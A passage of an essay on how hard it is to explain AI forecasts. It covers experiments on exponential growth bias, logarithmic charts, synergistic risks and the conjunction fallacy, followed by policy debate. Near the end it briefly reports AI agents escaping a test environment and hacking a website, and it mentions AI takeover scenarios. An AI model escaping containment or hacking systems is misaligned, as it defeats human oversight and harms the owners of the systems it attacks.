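Leaving out a feedback loop can make a forecast too high or too low. The 1960 population formula included the loop that sped growth up but not the fall in births that slowed it down. Many AI forecasters made the reverse mistake and gave too little weight to acceleration. Todd says his early forecasts often fell halfway between the older trend and the faster one that began in 2024, but the faster one continued.

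Forecasts that assume a fixed limit are less reliable when people can substitute one input for another. Nordhaus made this point about resources, and AI developers have since made a similar substitution by improving models through reinforcement learning and longer reasoning as well as larger training runs. Policy can also change the outcome, as it did for sulphur dioxide, but it has to take effect faster than the harm grows, and air pollution laws had decades to work.

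Short forecasts leave less time for any of this, which helps explain why trend extrapolation has done well in AI over one to three years. But forecasts covering the same number of years can span very different amounts of growth. At METR's long-run doubling time of 196 days, a time horizon doubles 5.6 times in three years. A population growing at 2% a year would take about 190 years to grow by the same factor. Even a short AI forecast can therefore extend to levels of capability far outside anyone's experience.

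Accuracy has also depended on what was being forecast. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) reviews a scenario that Kokotajlo wrote in 2021 about the years to 2026, and finds that its technical forecasts held up but its political and cultural ones mostly did not. The risk of catastrophe depends on political and cultural developments as well as technical ones. In the 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found no significant correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk, so a good record of forecasting benchmarks does not yet show whose estimate of catastrophe to trust.

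## Why joint projections are hard to explain

Forecasters have to explain even accurate joint projections to the people who must act on them. Understanding these projections requires an intuitive grasp of exponential growth and of how separate probabilities combine, and experiments show that most people judge both poorly. The experiments mostly concern epidemics, household finance and games of chance, so applying them to AI takes some inference.

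### One exponential curve

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to underestimate exponential growth. Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria published the first experiment on it in 1975. They showed people a pollution index for five successive years (3, 7, 20, 55 and 148) and asked for an intuitive estimate of its value five years later. The index grows about 2.7-fold a year, so the correct answer is about 22,000. Someone who added the last yearly increase, 93, each year would get 613. In tasks like this, it was not unusual for two-thirds of participants to give answers below a tenth of the correct value.

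People do seem to multiply, but by far too little. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, a 1978 paper by Wagenaar and Han Timmers, the exponent that people apply is typically less than a fifth of the true one. At exactly a fifth, people would treat 2.7-fold annual growth as 1.2-fold and predict that the pollution index would reach only about 400. As the title indicates, seeing more of the series doesn't help. A longer record of AI progress may therefore do little to improve people's intuitive forecasts.

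*Exponential Growth Bias and Household Finance* (Stango and Zinman, 2009) found that households with stronger exponential growth bias borrow more and save less than otherwise similar ones.

In March 2020, when American coronavirus cases were doubling about every three days, Lammers, Crusius and Gast asked Americans recruited online to estimate the number of cases on each of five recent days (*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, 2020). The average estimates rose in almost a straight line, and participants underestimated the growth over the period by 45.7%. Their estimates were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two. If people misjudge AI progress in the same way, they could overestimate today's systems and still be unprepared for next year's.

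Conservatives underestimated the growth more than liberals did, so mistakes in arithmetic may not be the only cause of the error. Lammers and colleagues connect the difference to President Trump's early remarks playing down the virus. Jäckle and Ettensperger (2021), in *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, repeated the experiment with German students in November 2020, after months of news about the pandemic, and still found a similarly strong bias.

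### Charts with a logarithmic scale

Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic chart, and people are good at extending straight lines. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, asked 521 people to continue trends in scatterplots, and their linear extrapolations were precise and mostly unbiased. This suggests that logarithmic charts, which AI forecasters often use, should help, but the results of experiments comparing linear and logarithmic charts appear to conflict.

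In *The scale of COVID-19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 Americans the same curve of COVID-19 deaths on either a linear or a logarithmic scale and asked in which of two weeks deaths had risen more. 84% answered correctly with the linear chart but only 41% with the logarithmic one, according to their article for the London School of Economics, *The public doesn't understand logarithmic graphs often used to portray COVID-19*. Both groups were about equally confident.

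Participants also predicted the total number of deaths a week ahead, and both groups guessed too high. The total rose from 39,014 to 54,256, while the average prediction was 63,429 with the linear chart and 71,250 with the logarithmic one. The two groups therefore expected about 60% and 110% more new deaths than occurred. The epidemic was slowing by then, and people who underestimate exponential growth can still overestimate a curve that has begun to flatten.

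The group shown the logarithmic chart expected more deaths but was less worried. Romano and colleagues suggest that the flatter curve looked reassuring, while the large numbers at the top of the axis led people to predict more deaths. They recommend linear charts for the general public.

In *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021) showed 122 volunteers the first 20 days of an imaginary outbreak and asked them to predict the number of cases on day 30. Predictions were more accurate with logarithmic charts than with linear ones, although the researchers had explained the logarithmic charts beforehand. Volunteers underestimated most when a linear chart's axis was tall enough for a much larger outbreak, which made the early growth hard to see. A linear chart of several AI capabilities could hide the early growth of one of them in the same way.

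*Is my visualization better than yours?* (2023), an experiment with 99 students in Lithuania, offers a convincing explanation for the conflict, which is that the best chart depends on the task. When students had to read a value, 86% were right with the linear chart and 42% with the logarithmic one. When they had to judge which of two other countries' paths an outbreak would follow, 60% were right with the linear chart and 96% with the logarithmic one. Students typically misread a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 as 500, when it was about 300. Computer science students did no better than language students until both groups had a short lesson, which helped the computer science students more.

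On a logarithmic chart of AI time horizons, the point halfway between 1 hour and 100 hours is 10 hours, but many readers would probably read it as about 50. They might still judge the direction of the trend correctly. A forecaster who wants people to understand both the current level and the direction should probably show a linear chart as well as a logarithmic one.

### Risks that make each other worse

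Radon, a radioactive gas that collects in some homes, and smoking both cause lung cancer. *FRESH*, a report on a trial to reduce radon and tobacco smoke in homes, puts the lifetime risk of lung cancer from radon at 62 in 1,000 for people who have ever smoked and 7 in 1,000 for people who never have. If the risks of radon and smoking added, radon would add the same amount to each group's risk, but it adds about nine times as much for people who have smoked. *Effects of spatial variation in dose delivery* describes the interaction as multiplicative or somewhat weaker.

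People don't easily grasp that one risk can amplify another. Hampson, Andrews and colleagues (1998), in *Lay Understanding of Synergistic Risk*, interviewed 50 people, a third of whom knew little or nothing about radon. All of them read an information brochure, but their ratings showed no awareness that radon and smoking make each other more dangerous. The study was small, and people might do better with hazards more familiar than radon.

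*Assessing Perceptions of Synergistic Health Risk* (Hampson, Andrews and colleagues, 2003) asked 604 people to rate combinations of hazards, including drink-driving. A person counted as perceiving the interaction if they rated the combination as riskier than each hazard alone. This is a weak test, because someone who thought the two risks merely add up would also pass it.

The larger the interaction between two hazards, the fewer people believe it is possible. People who accept one often have a mechanism in mind, such as a chemical reaction between two drugs, while others add one hazard to the other. An audience that hears about progress in biology, hacking and persuasion would therefore probably add the dangers together, unless the speaker explained how one makes another worse. A cyberattack on hospital records that delays the response to an outbreak is an easy mechanism to grasp. Adding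 is sometimes correct, though, because some of the dangers are separate.

### "And", "or" and vivid stories

Other experiments concern chances rather than amounts of harm. In 1973 the psychologist Maya Bar-Hillel offered people bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag. The choices included these three:

- Draw a red marble once, from a bag that is half red (a 50% chance).
- Draw red seven times in a row, from a bag that is 90% red and refilled after each draw (48%).
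- Draw red at least once in seven tries, from a bag that is 10% red and refilled after each draw (52%).

Most people preferred the second bet to the first and the first to the third, the reverse of the correct order. They overestimated the chance of winning the conjunctive bet and underestimated the chance of winning the disjunctive one. The usual explanation is that people start from the chance of success on a single draw, 90% for the conjunctive bet and 10% for the disjunctive one, and adjust it too little.

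Adding a condition to a story can never make it more likely, but people often judge the more detailed story to be more likely, an error called the conjunction fallacy. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested this on professional forecasters in 1982. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The second group's typical estimate was 0.47%, more than three times the first group's 0.14%. The invasion supplied a reason for the break in relations, which made the break easier to imagine.

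Naming examples of a category of events can also make the whole category seem more likely. According to Tversky and Derek Koehler's support theory (1994), people judge how likely an event is by how much evidence its description brings to mind, and examples bring more to mind. In one of their experiments, people put the chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes at 58% on average. When people instead estimated the chances of heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, the estimates added up to 73%.

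Different ways of presenting biology, cyber and persuasion together should therefore produce different errors. The predictions in this table are inferences from the experiments above, none of which were about AI.

| What the audience hears | Probable error |
|---|---|
| Each ability is growing exponentially | Future abilities seem too weak |
| The harms make each other worse | The combined harm seems too small |
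| A disaster needs all three abilities | The disaster seems too likely |
| Any one of the abilities could cause a disaster | A disaster seems too unlikely |
| A detailed story links all three | The story seems more likely than a disaster of any kind |
| A list names many possible disasters | The total seems more likely than it would for one broad category |

The fourth and sixth rows show opposite errors, although both concern separate routes to disaster. Bar-Hillel's participants knew the chance of each draw but misjudged the total, whereas Tversky and Koehler's had to estimate each part themselves, and their errors accumulated. An audience might make either error. A vivid story or a long list could leave people too frightened of the same joint risks they might otherwise underestimate, so an inability to grasp exponentials doesn't fully explain their misjudgments.

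### The reaction to Coxon

These effects create a dilemma for anyone warning about AI. A general claim sounds vague, but a specific scenario that is easier to picture is also less likely to come true.

Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 10%. A speaker illustrates it with a story that specifies the kind of attacker, the weapon and the way around the defences, and each detail has a one-in-five chance of being right if a catastrophe happens. The whole story then has a 0.08% chance of happening. A critic who proved it impossible would lower the overall chance from 10% to about 9.9%, but the audience might reasonably feel that the speaker had lost the argument.

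After Coxon's resignation post spread, he wrote that it was "very difficult to convey specific scenarios" and that he needed to work on explaining how AI would end humanity. *How AI could put humanity at risk*, an Associated Press article published in the Los Angeles Times, includes this remark and describes scenarios involving nuclear war, biological weapons, an AI that pursues its goal at humanity's expense and a takeover of the internet. It reports objections to several of them, but each objection applies to only one scenario. RAND researchers concluded that AI could not "at present" cause the use of nuclear weapons, because of safeguards in the command systems, and in their biological scenario people rather than an AI carry out the attack. Some experts call the internet takeover far-fetched.

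Coxon's critics wanted a different kind of detail. Forlini complained that Coxon pointed to no project that could be shut down, proposed no legislation and shared no emails or examples of companies ignoring warning signs. The technology journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", and predicted that it would lead to terrible policy. Coxon could have been more specific about misconduct and legislation without making his forecast less likely, because neither requires a guess about how the world might end.

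Forlini sees some value in the vagueness of Coxon's post, since other researchers may find it easier to speak up if they don't have to prove everything. But it left ordinary readers without anything they could do. A friend of Forlini's who covers arts and culture asked her what she thought about "the impending AI apocalypse" and how to respond, and she says the post has no answer.

One of her theories about why the post spread suggests a partial solution. AI agents from OpenAI had recently escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face's website, which gave the public a concrete example of AI going wrong. When an event has already happened, a speaker can describe it in detail without making the claim less likely, but it is still only weak evidence for a much larger disaster.

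### Why policymakers find the claims hard to assess

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei argues that AI advances much faster than lawmakers act. In four years, he writes, AI went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, while Congress can take several years to act. If AISI's cyber time horizon keeps doubling every 4.7 months, it will grow about 34-fold in the two years that a bill might take to pass.

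Amodei attributes the difficulty only partly to speed. He says that people who looked only at what AI could do at the time saw something like the latest consumer app, and that he found it hard to convince most of them it needed more than light regulation. He concedes that they had a point, because nobody knew what form the dangers would take, and rules written in 2023 or 2024 might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real risks. Anthropic therefore supported laws requiring companies to disclose their safety tests, and waited for clearer evidence before asking for more.

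By Amodei's account, policymakers became more open to action because Mythos Preview showed that AI could threaten computer systems of national importance. Even now, he wants regulation aimed at the dangers emerging today, with stricter measures to follow if AI becomes a threat to humanity as a whole. So although he is one of the best-known believers in exponential AI progress, he does not ask governments to legislate yet for the most advanced capabilities he expects. He also runs a company that such laws would regulate, which gives him an interest in what they contain.

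In 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, described the same problem from the policymaker's side. He imagines a senior official who is already dealing with a war in Europe, a trade crisis, tension between the United States and China, and groups planning attacks on the public. An earnest young person with a PhD then says that something like a god will arrive in two years, and that everyone will die unless the official makes this the priority. Clark thinks that people with such beliefs often don't realise how crazy they sound.

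Suppose the official acts anyway. If the policy works, it prevents a disaster that most people had never heard of and most of the rest didn't expect. The AI experts say that the measures were the minimum necessary and that the danger has since grown. Clark's official can't tell whether the policy was good, and time may not help much, because in the hazard models ten years without a catastrophe were compatible with very different levels of risk. Laws against smaller and more frequent harms, such as ransomware, are easier to judge because officials can count the attacks.

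### What sceptics say

Joint projections may also be hard to explain because the argument itself is weak. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, a researcher at the cybersecurity firm SentinelOne, told the Associated Press that the doomsday arguments "just don't really hold water". He calls them science fiction and says that AI companies find them tempting because they attract a certain kind of recruit. He also sits on OpenAI's Frontier Risk Council, so his doubts are hard to attribute to ignorance of AI.

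His point about recruitment gives a reason to distrust the companies, but it doesn't show that their argument is wrong. Citing exponential growth bias is an equally weak answer to a sceptic, because a person can understand exponential growth and still doubt that the curve will continue, that the abilities combine in the way the speaker assumes, or that they lead to mass deaths.

A better way to tell the two explanations apart would be to correct the bias and see who changes their mind. If sceptics became more worried once they could extend the curves correctly, poor intuition would have been part of the problem. If they could do the arithmetic but still disagreed, the speaker would need better evidence for the other steps in the argument.

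### Formats that researchers have tested

The clearest results come from Schonger and Sele's *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases* (2020). They asked 459 students at Swiss universities, none in science or engineering, about a country with 974 cases of a disease. Measures such as social distancing would slow the daily growth in cases from 26% to 9%, or equivalently lengthen the doubling time from three days to eight. Without a calculator, some students estimated how many cases the measures would prevent in 30 days, and others estimated how much time the country would gain before it reached a million cases.

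| Growth stated as | Benefit stated as | Correct answer | Median answer | Share who underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daily growth rate | Cases avoided | about 986,000 | 8,600 | 94% |
| Doubling time | Cases avoided | about 984,000 | 82,000 | 87% |
| Daily growth rate | Days gained | 50 | 60 | 44% |
| Doubling time | Days gained | 50 | 50 | 36% |

Doubling times and days gained make the arithmetic much easier. Going from 974 cases to a million takes about ten doublings, which is 30 days at three days each or 80 days at eight, so the slower rate gains 50 days. A student asked for the number of cases instead has to keep doubling 974. The time format removed the tendency to guess too low, but many students now guessed too high.

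Schonger and Sele report that students who knew about exponential growth bias still drastically underestimated the growth. A second experiment, reported in *Intuition and exponential growth* (2021), again found much less bias when growth was expressed as doubling times rather than growth rates.

Short instructions can help too. Lammers and colleagues told one group that many people wrongly imagine steady growth and that cases were doubling every three days. This partly corrected the group's estimates and increased its support for social distancing. In another experiment, everyone knew the doubling time and predicted the number of cases 15 days ahead. Participants who first made four intermediate estimates, three days apart, gave final figures 173% higher than those who estimated only the final number. They too became more supportive of social distancing.

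A speaker can also describe growth through a quantity that falls. Timmers and Wagenaar, in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, found that people made considerably smaller errors with a falling series than with a rising one. If the data supported it, a speaker could say, for example, that the cost of a successful cyberattack halves every so many months.

All these formats help people follow an assumption of exponential growth, but they can't show that the assumption is true. American cases were doubling about every three days when Lammers and colleagues ran their experiments in March. In the week that Romano and colleagues asked about in April, deaths were growing at a rate that would double them in about 15 days. Even a perfect extension of the March trend would have been badly wrong by then. A good explanation of an AI trend should therefore include what would slow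 it down.

For a single AI curve, the best of these formats is easy to use. AISI puts the cyber time horizon of the best models at roughly two hours, under its standard token cap. A speaker could say that three more doublings would take the horizon to 16 hours. That would take about 14 months at the current pace, or 24 months if each doubling took eight months, so the slowdown would delay a 16-hour horizon by ten months. This is clearer than saying that the horizon grows by 16% a month and asking how much shorter it would be in two years if growth slowed to 9%, which few people could work out in their heads.

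There is much less evidence on how to explain combinations. The radon brochure failed, and Dawson, Johnson and Luke observe in *Helping Individuals to Understand Synergistic Risks* that little is known about the best way to explain risks that interact. The experiments suggest that a speaker could try giving a separate date for each ability, saying whether the threat needs all of them or only one, and describing how one makes another more dangerous. If a threat requires three abilities and the audience hears dates of 2028, 2030 and 2038 for them, it can see that 2038 is the date that matters without multiplying anything.
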